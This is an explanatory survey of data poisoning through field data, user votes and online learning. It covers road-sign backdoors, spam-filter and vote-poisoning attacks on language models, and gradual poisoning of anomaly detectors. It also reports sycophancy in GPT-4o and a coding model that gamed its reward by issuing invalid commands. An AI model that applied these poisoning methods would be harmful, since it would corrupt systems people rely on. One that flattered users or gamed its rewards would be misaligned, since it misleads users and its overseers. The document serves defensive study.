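# Poisoning through field data and online learning: development fault or operational attack?

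## How data from use becomes training data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker deliberately influences that data, rather than the finished system, so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that was learning to recognise computer worms. An attacker might break into a developer's database or publish a doctored dataset. But many developers now also train on field data, meaning data recorded while a product is in use, such as pictures from cars, ratings from shoppers, hospital records and readings from factory sensors. An attacker can corrupt field data without breaking into any system.

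Suppose someone sticks small yellow squares on road signs along streets where a manufacturer's cars pass every day. The cars record the signs, and the manufacturer adds some of the recordings to its training data. Months later, the manufacturer releases a new model that misreads signs with a yellow square.

### The loop from deployment back to training

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a fixed procedure for turning an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as "stop sign". In the training stage, a program adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a collection of examples. In supervised learning, each example has a label, the answer the model should give. In the deployment stage, the model receives new examples without labels and must produce the answers itself. If the developer trains the model only once, deployment follows training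 and the process ends there. A product that learns from use also needs a path from deployment back to training, with seven steps: record, select, label, store, retrain, test and release.

Self-driving companies have described in some detail how they turn driving data into training data. A fleet records far more than anyone could label, so selection starts in the car. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes event-triggered collection, in which software in the vehicle watches for emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters and gives those moments priority. This happens in "shadow" operation, where the driving software runs in the background while a human drives. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with first proposing such selection on mass-produced cars. In the overview's own design, every new recording,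 whether from a test vehicle or a customer's car, goes into temporary storage for a second selection. This step is designed to find valuable data rather than hostile data, though it is an obvious place to check for hostile data as well.

People or another model then label the recordings, which the developer adds to its existing data. *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an upgrade loop in which the cases a deployed model got wrong go back into simulation, testing and model updating together with the original dataset. A poisoned recording added to the developer's data can therefore be used in more than one round of training.

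Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) is an operator's own account of the last steps. An AI evaluator, the Critic, flags poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, tests the result in a simulator, and deploys the new version only once its safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk". A later post, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), adds automatic labelling to the cycle and says that feedback from riders and communities also helps the company find cases worth refining.

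*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2025), calls this loop a data flywheel and reports that Tesla's had taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. At that scale, people look at only a tiny fraction of the data. The loop also favors unusual data, because it is meant to find cases the current model gets wrong, such as an altered sign that confuses it.

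### Batch, online and federated learning

In batch retraining, the loop described so far, the developer collects field data, trains a new version offline, tests it and then releases it. The parameters change on the developer's machines when the developer chooses, and the version customers use stays the same until the release.

Batch retraining can be fast. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, retrains its model Composer on users' reactions in a cycle of about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into reward signals, and adjusts all the model's parameters accordingly. It then runs the new version against a set of tests and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. Cursor calls this "real-time" learning,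 but it is still batch retraining, because the company tests each new version before users receive it.

In online learning, a model's parameters change while it is in use, with no separate release step. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance's recommendation system does this. Clicks and likes enter a queue, a program joins each one to a description of the user and the item, and a training machine trains on the resulting examples as they arrive. Every few minutes, it sends the changed parameters to the machines that serve users, where they take effect at once. It sends only the changes because the whole model takes up several terabytes. The system also stores the examples for batch training, which engineers use when they change the model's design. A single fake click could therefore influence the live model within minutes and, much later, a redesigned model trained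 on the stored examples.

Writers use these terms loosely. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for developers, applies "online training" to any model that its developer retrains "continuously or at least frequently", which would include Composer. The international terminology standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is closer to the narrow sense, defining continuous learning as incremental training during a system's operation phase. The narrow sense is more useful for questions of responsibility, which depend on whether anyone had a chance to examine the new version before it went into use. According to Google's course, offline training gives ample opportunity to check a model before use, while online training calls for continuous monitoring and a way to return to an earlier snapshot if, for example,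 corrupt input data gets in.

Federated learning differs from both because training happens on the devices that hold the data. A central server sends the current model to many devices, each device trains it a little on its own data and sends back its changes to the parameters, and the server combines the changes. The raw data never leaves the device. Google has used the method for its mobile keyboard. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical population as one million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round, and typical training as 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

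In the federated learning workflow that Avent and colleagues describe, engineers test a model before it goes into general use. They compare several candidates, put the best through manual quality checks, try it against the old version on some devices, and then release it in stages so that they can withdraw it if it behaves badly. This launch process is usually the same as for any other model. Federated learning is defined by who computes the changes to the model, and the developer may or may not test the result before release. However, the developer cannot look at the training examples. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes a design in which a fleet of cars jointly trains models that detect cyberattacks. Compromised vehicles could send in poisoned changes together, so the server discards outlying changes before it combines the rest, and each car goes back to the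 previous version if the new one behaves oddly on the car's own validation data.

### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model's parameters, as a hostile device in federated learning partly can. Either may degrade a model across the board, but the developer will usually notice the drop in accuracy. Poisoning that leaves everyday performance intact is more worrying. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors that watch for cyberattacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its normal signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that it later misses a real attack.

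A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, such as the yellow square in the road-sign example. In the first demonstration on images, which Vassilev and colleagues date to 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training pictures and relabelled those pictures as a class of their choosing. The classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to that class.

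Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from a software security non-profit, explains that there is no code to review, humans can't interpret the parameters, and tests typically consist of normal cases. Keeping test data separate from training data, as the ISO/IEC standard's definition of test data requires, doesn't help much either, because both may contain yellow squares if they come from the same fleet.

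Someone who puts stickers on road signs can poison training data without access to the manufacturer's labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the example but not its label. Suppose the attacker puts square stickers only on speed-limit signs, which the manufacturer correctly labels as speed-limit signs. If the model comes to treat the square as evidence of a speed limit, it may later mistake a stop sign with a square on it for a speed-limit sign, and a reviewer would find no wrong labels in the training data. Squares on stop signs could instead confuse the automatic labeller, so that the manufacturer's own software stores the wrong label in the training data. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that also change the labels, but Vassilev and colleagues consider the clean-label assumptions more realistic. That seems right for field data, since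 the people who can influence what a car sees are mostly not the people who label it.

Evasion can look the same as poisoning to a bystander, but in evasion the attacker alters an input so that an existing model misreads it, without changing the model. Researchers have used stickers to make image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Removing the stickers ends the attack. In poisoning, images collected while a sticker was up can still damage the next model after the sticker is gone. One sticker can do both if it fools a passing car and the car then sends back the image for training.

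### Five moments

Safety engineers have their own vocabulary for things that go wrong.

- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm, such as a car that may not stop at a junction. A safety analysis has to identify it and someone has to control it.
- A **fault** is a defect inside a system, for instance a set of parameters that ties yellow squares to speed limits.
- A **failure** is the event in which the system stops doing its job: the car does not brake. A fault can sit in a system for months, or for good, without causing one.
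- An **attack** is a deliberate hostile act, whether against a system in use or against the work of building it.
- The **safety lifecycle** is the whole course of work, from first concept through design, testing and production to use and retirement, in which the maker finds hazards and keeps them under control.

These terms fit most accidents easily, but a poisoned model is harder to classify because the relevant events happen so far apart. It helps to separate five moments.

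| Moment | What happens | In the road-sign example | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | The attacker acts | March: someone sticks yellow squares on signs | The attacker, on a public road |
| Intake | The data enters the training store | April: recordings of the signs pass selection and labelling | The manufacturer's data team |
| Training | The developer trains a model on the data | September: the new model learns to misread signs with a square | The manufacturer's engineers |
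| Release | The developer deploys that model | November: the model passes its tests and goes out to the fleet | Whoever approves the release |
| Harm | Someone is hurt | January: a car takes a stop sign with a square for a speed-limit sign and hits a cyclist | The car, and its driver if it has one |

The intervals between intake, training and release depend on how the product learns. They can last months in batch retraining, as here, while in online learning all three steps may happen within a few minutes.

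Releasing the model does not always lead to harm. Waymo says it gives its cars detailed maps in addition to sensor data, and runs a separate onboard layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. A map that already shows the stop sign might well save the cyclist. A backdoor also requires the attacker to influence both what the model learns from and what it later sees, so the sign in January needs a yellow square too. If the attacker put the square there that week, they committed a second hostile act, this time against the model that fails, but if it has been there since March, there was only one hostile act.

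What went wrong can be dated to March, April or September, and the choice of date affects who was responsible. Calling it an operational attack, a hostile act against a system in use, points to March, when someone set out to deceive cars on the road. But those cars worked properly. They recorded what was in front of them, and the model they ran never changed. Calling it a development fault, a defect introduced while someone is building or modifying a system, points to September, when the bad parameters were created on the manufacturer's own computers. But the engineers may have followed their procedures exactly, with correct labels and clean test results. April is perhaps the least obvious candidate, but that is when recordings of a stranger's sticker became the manufacturer's data. It was also the last point at which the manufacturer could have kept the sticker out by discarding only a few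 recordings.

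## Routes by which users and outsiders can poison later versions

The yellow squares reached the manufacturer through its customers' cars. A fleet of cars is one intake channel, a route by which field data enters the training store. Other channels include spam reports, star ratings, thumbs-up buttons and sensor logs. What an attacker can do through a channel depends largely on who supplies the labels. An attacker who can write an email but not label it needs quite a different method from one who can only click "not spam".

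| Intake channel | What the attacker must control | Who supplies the label |
|---|---|---|
| Mail sent to a spam filter's users | The text of some emails | The recipients, usually correctly |
| Spam reports, ratings and likes | Many user accounts | The attacker, by voting |
| Votes on a chatbot's answers | Prompts and votes | The attacker, but the model writes the answer |
| Fleet recordings | Something the cameras see, or a car | Annotators, labelling software or the driver's own actions |
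| Plant sensor data | At least one sensor | The current detector, by staying silent |
| Federated updates | One or more devices | The attacker's device |

### Spam reports and ratings

Spam filters have the longest history of this kind of poisoning. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) recounts a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing a filter. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

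*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) examined how far an attacker could corrupt a spam filter by sending it email. The target was SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, in an organisation that regularly retrains it on everyone's mail. The attacker writes the messages, and the recipients correctly label them as spam. The damage comes from how SpamBayes scores individual words. If the training set holds equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, a word's raw score is the share of messages containing it that are spam.

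Suppose a training set has 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the word "invoice" appears in 20 legitimate messages and 5 spam ones. Its raw spam score is 5/25, or 0.2. The attacker then sends 101 spam messages, each containing an entire English dictionary. "Invoice" now appears in 106 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.84. The scores of thousands of other ordinary words rise too. In the experiments, after 101 such messages, the filter failed to recognise so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing by keeping it. A spammer benefits when people switch the filter off.

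Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower attack, in which a contractor sends spam containing rival bidders' names to a client so that the client's filter hides the rivals' bids. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target message could change how the filter classified 60% of the 20 target messages.

The dictionary attack is less subtle than the 1% figure suggests, because its messages are enormous. Nelson and colleagues point out that when these messages made up 2% of the mail, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages combined, so anyone who measured the training set by words would notice.

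There is good evidence that attackers try to poison spam filters through the labels users give their mail, but much less about how often they succeed. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where bots used hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Their method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate, but doesn't say whether any of them worked.

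An attacker can also rely on other people's software to label poisoned samples. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case at VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through many antivirus programs. Researchers at the security company McAfee found that someone had used a code-altering tool to produce many variants of one piece of ransomware. Some of the variants could not run but still received the label of the original ransomware family, so a detector trained on them would learn from invalid samples. This is evidence that bad samples reached VirusTotal, but it does not show that they damaged a model.

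In recommendation systems a click or a like often serves as the label, so anyone with enough fake accounts can supply labels in bulk. Organised groups do abuse ratings. Bursztein describes how, in 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings, which may not have relied on a trained model.

*The Like Trap* (2026) tests a slower method that gets the likes from genuine users, in this case AI agents that browse and like posts. The recommender picks posts similar to those an agent has already liked. The attacker adds 200 posts in five stages. Posts from the first two stages collected many likes in the first 100 rounds, and posts from the last stage appeared mainly after that. Because the attack builds up a history of likes, it is closer to manipulating a user's profile than to corrupting a shared model. People may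 also be harder to lead than agents.

The best-known case of users corrupting a product is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter and two messaging services in March 2016. In less than a day it was posting racist and misogynist messages, CNN (2016) reported, and Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack". Some of those posts are no evidence of learning, because Tay repeated whatever came next when a user told it to "repeat after me". In a better example from the AI Incident Database, a user innocently asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied with a line about Hitler that nobody had told it to repeat. Tay had probably picked this up from other users, though it is hard to tell from outside whether its parameters had changed or it was reusing stored phrases. Microsoft took Tay offline and promised, in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), to bring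 it back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

### Votes on a language model's answers

Chatbot developers train a language model first on large amounts of text and then on people's preferences between answers. Some of those preferences come from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's responses to train its models. This route looks hard to attack, since users only vote on answers that the model writes.

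Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way round that obstacle. They invented an animal called a wag. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and say either that wags live in the African jungle or that no such species exists, then upvotes the false answer whenever it appears. The coin flip matters because the attacker can't upvote an answer that never appears, and an upvote changes the model little if it always gives that answer anyway.

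The researchers simulated 2,000 votes, 10% of them from the attacker, and trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on them. The model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice tests before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts also included the question "What is a Wag?". Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer watching that score would have seen nothing wrong.

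Adding more honest voters may not help much. In a test with false financial news, mixing 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. They suggest this is because ordinary votes are about other things and so don't cancel out the poisoned votes, which all push in one direction.

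However, people rarely give a chatbot two statements to choose from. When the researchers asked the model what a wag was, it answered as it had before the poisoning, even with 40% of 5,000 votes poisoned. It took 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000 to get the false answer in 16% of responses. Insecure code was much easier to teach. With 200 poisoned votes, the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think this is probably because the model could already write the code both ways, so the votes only had to make one more likely. Shifting a model between existing behaviours is therefore a more realistic threat than teaching it a new falsehood.

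The attack also depends on the training method. With DPO, a common alternative, the paper reports just 11% on the multiple-choice test, though it describes this result as comparable. A single ordinary user could in principle carry out the attack, but would have to cast a hundred votes or more, all in the same direction. Hillel and colleagues did not test a commercial service, and if a provider limited each user's influence, the attacker would need more accounts.

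Other papers report attacks that used much less poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) cites work by Pathmanathan and colleagues, who planted backdoors by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, and by Wu and colleagues, who manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. But such attacks generally assume an attacker who can write the answers as well as vote on them, or who can alter a stored dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, lets the attacker choose which comparisons to flip in a fixed collection, which an ordinary user cannot do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds data, rather than flipping existing labels, may need a large poisoned set. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that hostile inputs can also reach the retraining data of chatbots' safety filters and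 make the filters block harmless requests.

All of these are laboratory results. Two incident reports use the word "poisoning", but neither establishes that someone corrupted a model through its users' data. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) concerns instructions hidden in links and "Summarize with AI" buttons, a practice in which more than 50 companies were implicated. The instructions change an assistant's stored memory without changing the model's parameters. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in injecting false data and backdoors into large models. Its AI-written summary doesn't specify how the data got into training.

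### An accident through the same channel

User votes appear to have contributed to a serious failure in 2025 that involved no attacker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

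Several checks failed to stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because the other results were positive. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

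The trial with users was a poor check for this fault because it measured much the same thing as the votes used in training, namely whether people liked the answers. A road-sign test drawn from the same fleet as the training data has a similar weakness. Searching the votes for signs of an attack would also have found nothing, because no one had hijacked an account or coordinated with anyone else.

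Cursor's programming assistant went wrong in a different way. According to Jackson and colleagues, the company at first discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command. The model therefore learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid commands as bad examples. Later the model began asking users more questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, and engineers had to change the reward again. The invalid commands resulted from a rule for discarding data, so removing suspicious examples is not automatically safe.

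### Fleet recordings

To poison a car fleet's data from the roadside, an attacker needs passing cars to record the altered scene, the selection software to select that recording, and the labelling process to give it a label that helps the attack. Selection may be the biggest obstacle. If cars prioritise moments such as emergency braking, they may never upload a recording of a sign with a sticker on it that no driver reacts to. An attacker could improve the odds by causing such an event near the sign, but this would draw attention to it.

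Automatic labelling may then mislabel a staged scene, and the wrong label may be accepted as correct. Labelling software can use the whole recording, including frames in which the sign is close and easy to read, so it will often correct the car's mistakes. But if it was trained on much the same data as the driving model, a sticker that makes one misread the sign may have the same effect on the other. Their agreement then looks like confirmation, even though both have made the same mistake.

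Some driving models learn by imitation, with the driver's actions as labels. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes a clean-label attack on such models. The attacker finds the images in a dataset where the demonstrator took the action the attacker wants, and adds a small patch to them without changing the recorded actions. A model trained on this data may come to associate the patch with the action. On a real road, someone might get a similar effect by putting stickers only in places where drivers already brake, so that honest drivers supply the labels. This is an extrapolation from an attack on stored data, and recordings from a handful of junctions could easily be too small a share of the fleet's data to have an effect.

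Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated such an attack against a real fleet pipeline, from a scene on the road to a released model. Most research on driving assumes that the attacker has already poisoned the dataset. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which studies models that label every pixel of a street scene, assumes that the attacker inserts triggers while the developer is acquiring data. Han, Xu and colleagues also studied physical backdoor attacks against lane detection, in 2022 work cited in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025).

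After collecting data, developers often enlarge the dataset with artificial variations of its examples, which could in principle dilute the poison. Lazrag and Gonzalez-Manzano (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, tested this on public datasets of the 3D scans that self-driving cars use, generating the variations with a neural network. The poison survived, spread into the generated data and disturbed the decisions of models that classified that data.

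An attacker with more technical access could poison the data without doing anything at the roadside. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists intercepting data during collection as a route for poisoning, and a car's owner may be able to tamper with the data it sends. The lack of a public demonstration is only weak evidence that such attacks would fail, because outside researchers can't see which recordings a manufacturer selects or how it labels them, and a manufacturer that found poisoned data would have little reason to announce it.

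### Industrial detectors

Vassilev and colleagues take their example of plant detectors from *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020). Such a detector learns to predict a plant's sensor readings from their normal pattern. It raises an alarm if, at every moment in a short window, its prediction for at least one signal is off by more than a fixed threshold. When operators retrain the detector, they leave out any data that set off an alarm.

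Nobody labels the data used to retrain the detector by hand. Data counts as normal if the current detector raises no alarm. An attacker who controls one sensor, perhaps by replacing it or sending false readings over its cable, can therefore report values that are only slightly wrong. These readings raise no alarm, so they go into the next round of training, and the retrained detector tolerates slightly larger errors. The attacker repeats this until the detector accepts the reading needed for the real attack, such as a low water level when the tank is full, which makes the controller keep pumping until the tank overflows. The false readings must not distort the detector so much that it raises alarms during normal operation, because that would reveal the attack.

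Kravchik and colleagues tested this on recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, using seven attacks that falsified water levels. Their simpler method moved the false readings towards the target in steps as large as possible without triggering the detector. When the detector used sequences of two readings, all seven attacks succeeded after 1 to 11 poisoned samples, each a stretch of false readings. When it used sequences of 30, six attacks succeeded, after 5 to 39 samples. Gradual attacks were the easiest to hide, and they had to make the detector stricter to test these properly. A stricter threshold generally slowed the poisoning and sometimes prevented it.

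The experiment favored the attacker, who knew the detector's parameters and when it would retrain. Kravchik and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that state-backed groups often attack industrial plants. The researchers had no access to the plant, so they simulated the attacks by altering recorded data. At a working plant, an operator might notice a long campaign, and the normal drift of the signals could undo the poison before the attacker was ready to use it.

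Still, the method shows a weakness in using the current model to filter the next one's training data, because any hostile data the filter misses can be used for retraining. The attacker must also falsify the sensor at two separate times, first during retraining and then, much more drastically, to cause the overflow.

### Federated updates

An attacker who controls a device in federated learning has more freedom than any of these other attackers, because the device computes its own change to the parameters. The attacker can send whatever change would produce the behaviour they want, without making any fake examples.

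In a large population, an attacker's main difficulty is getting a device selected for training. Suppose there are 10 million phones and the server picks 1,000 at random for each round, numbers within the ranges that Avent and colleagues give. Each phone then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked in a given round, and less than a 10% chance of being picked even once in 1,000 rounds. To average one hostile phone per round, the attacker would need to control about 10,000 of them. If the participants are a few dozen hospitals that all contribute to every round, an attacker needs to compromise only one hospital to take part each time.

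If the server averages the changes it receives, an attacker who controls one device can do serious damage in a single round. A change 1,000 times larger than it should be can outweigh the others and move the shared model wherever the attacker wants. Discarding outlying changes, as in the design for connected cars, forces the attacker to send smaller changes from more devices or over more rounds.

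## How the retraining schedule changes what an attacker can do

How much an attacker can achieve by adding a little false data at a time depends on how long that data keeps its influence. If a system gives equal weight to all the data it has ever received, each new example changes it less than the one before. But if it drops old examples as new ones arrive, a patient attacker can gradually replace its entire definition of normal. A running mean, the simplest online learner, shows how large the difference is.

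### A detector that follows its data

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a detector that represents each event, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space. The detector accepts a new point as normal if it lies within a distance r of the mean of the points accepted so far, and otherwise raises an alarm. It updates the mean after each point it accepts. The attacker wants the detector to accept a target point that lies well beyond this distance. The attacker knows the mean and can send new points, but can't change old ones.

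The attacker's best move is to send a point at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. Suppose the detector starts with n points and keeps every point it accepts. The first hostile point is one of n + 1, so it moves the mean by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i hostile points, the total shift is

r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r × ln(1 + i/n).

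Now suppose the detector keeps only n points and drops one at random whenever it accepts a new one. On average the dropped point lies at the current mean, so every hostile point moves the mean by r/n, however many came before it. After i hostile points, the shift is r × i/n. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs roughly these numbers of points:

| Shift needed | Detector keeps every point | Detector keeps 1,000 points |
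|---|---|---|
| r | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3r | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5r | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Dropping the oldest point, or the one closest to the new arrival, doesn't make the detector secure either. Keeping every point helps a great deal, but it makes the detector almost as slow to follow honest changes as malicious ones. Network traffic varies with the time of day and the software people use, and a detector that can't keep up will raise false alarms. Operators therefore let it forget old data so that it can adapt, and the attacker exploits this forgetting.

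Both formulas assume that only hostile points arrive, which is rarely true. If the attacker supplies a share p of the points and the detector keeps a fixed number of points, each hostile point pushes the mean forward by r/n. Honest points lie, on average, at the original mean, so each pulls the mean back by an average of D/n, where D is the shift so far. These effects balance when p × r = (1 − p) × D, so the expected shift never exceeds r × p/(1 − p). An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can expect to move the mean by only about 0.05r, even with unlimited time. A shift of 3r would require 75% of the traffic.

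This limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting honest points. If the mean moves so far that some honest points set off alarms, those points no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore analyse a detector that stops learning and returns to a safe state when false alarms pass a threshold.

The attacker may not need to move the mean far. When Kloft and Laskov tested 20 types of attack against recorded web traffic, the attacks lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the accepted region. By their formula, an attacker would have to supply about 5% to 15% of the traffic to hide one. In a simulation of one such attack, 14% was too little and 16% was enough. That is a lot of traffic on a busy website, but someone who has taken over a sensor in a water plant supplies all of that sensor's readings, so no genuine readings from it pull the mean back.

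### Boiling the frog

If an operator retrains a detector every week, an attacker can poison it in weekly steps. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examines a detector for an internet provider's backbone network. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across the network's links, and it raises an alarm when traffic doesn't fit them. Each week the operator retrains the detector on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it flagged.

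Before flooding a victim with traffic through this network, the attacker adds junk traffic, or "chaff", along the route the flood will take. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more, so the retrained detector treats large swings there as normal.

The same group had measured the effect in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using traffic from Abilene, an American research network. The detector missed 4% of floods without poisoning and 24% after one week of chaff that raised traffic along the route by 10% on average.

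In a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more each week. As with the water plant's detector, each round of retraining makes the next step possible. When traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of getting a flood through. The retraining schedule determines how long such an attack takes. With quarterly retraining and steps of the same size, three rounds would take most of a year.

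Gradual poisoning doesn't always succeed. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that neural-network detectors trained online for industrial plants were more robust to it. Later that year, they and Biggio carried out the successful attacks on the water plant's detector, so the first result may have depended on the attack and set-up they tried.

### Where in the stream to attack

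Most online learners are more complicated than a running mean. Many use online gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each example to reduce the error on that example. The size of the adjustment depends on the learning rate, which often falls over time so that the model stabilizes.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) asked which examples in a stream an attacker should alter to achieve each of two goals. In the "semi-online" setting, the attacker cares only about the final model, as when a developer trains on a stream and then freezes the model for use. In the "fully-online" setting, the model is in use while it learns, like ByteDance's recommender, and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible over the whole period.

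The best examples to alter depended on the attacker's goal and the learning rate. If only the final model mattered and the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the most effective attacks altered examples near the end, when little clean data remained to undo the damage. If every version mattered, they tended to alter early examples, which affect all later versions. When the learning rate fell quickly, early examples were best for both goals. By the hundredth example, the fast-falling rate was a hundredth of its starting value and the slow-falling rate was a tenth, so under the fast-falling rate the first few examples largely determined the model. Learners with a fast-falling rate were the most vulnerable, and the final model was easier to attack than the full sequence of versions. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the parameters over many recent steps so that no version depends heavily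 on a few examples, but they did not test this.

These attacks assume that the attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, and can rewrite chosen examples. Someone who puts stickers on road signs can't know what passing cars will record next week. The experiments also used streams of only 400 examples and linear two-class classifiers. The results are good evidence that timing matters in online learning, but they don't show how much damage a real outsider could do.

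### Full retraining and fine-tuning

In batch retraining, the developer chooses how much old data to use alongside the new. Suppose the car manufacturer has 10 million training images, including a new batch of 100,000, and 200 of the new images show a yellow square. If it trains a new model on all the images, the poisoned ones make up 0.002% of the data. If it fine-tunes the existing model by continuing to train it on the new batch alone, they make up 0.2%. Fine-tuning takes much less computation, but it makes the attacker's share of the data a hundred times larger.

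The two methods also differ in how the manufacturer can remove the poison. With full retraining, the 200 images go into every new model until someone deletes them, after which the manufacturer can train a clean model from scratch. With fine-tuning, the images might be used only once, but each version starts from the parameters of the last, so deleting the images doesn't remove what the model learned from them. The manufacturer would have to go back to a version from before the poisoned batch and repeat the later updates. Developers can also mix some old data into each new batch, which gives results between the two.

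Continual learning is training on a sequence of tasks or batches, and several 2026 papers study how to poison it. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) considers attacks that target future iterations of a model. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker can poison part of the data for every task. The learner no longer has the data from earlier tasks, so it can't simply compare new examples with old ones.

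*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) covers a common family of methods that discourage each update from moving the parameters too far. It proves that no defence for these methods succeeds if the attacker can poison a fixed proportion of the tasks and distort the data by any amount. Defence is possible if attacks are infrequent, because the learner can check tasks against one another, or if each attack can add only a limited amount of noise. The running-mean detector limits the noise in each attack, since it never accepts a point further than r from the mean.

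### Number or share

Whether the hundredfold difference between 0.002% and 0.2% matters depends on whether an attack needs a certain share of the training data or a certain number of examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, in the largest experiments of their kind at the time. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each was the beginning of an ordinary document followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained 72 models, three for each combination.

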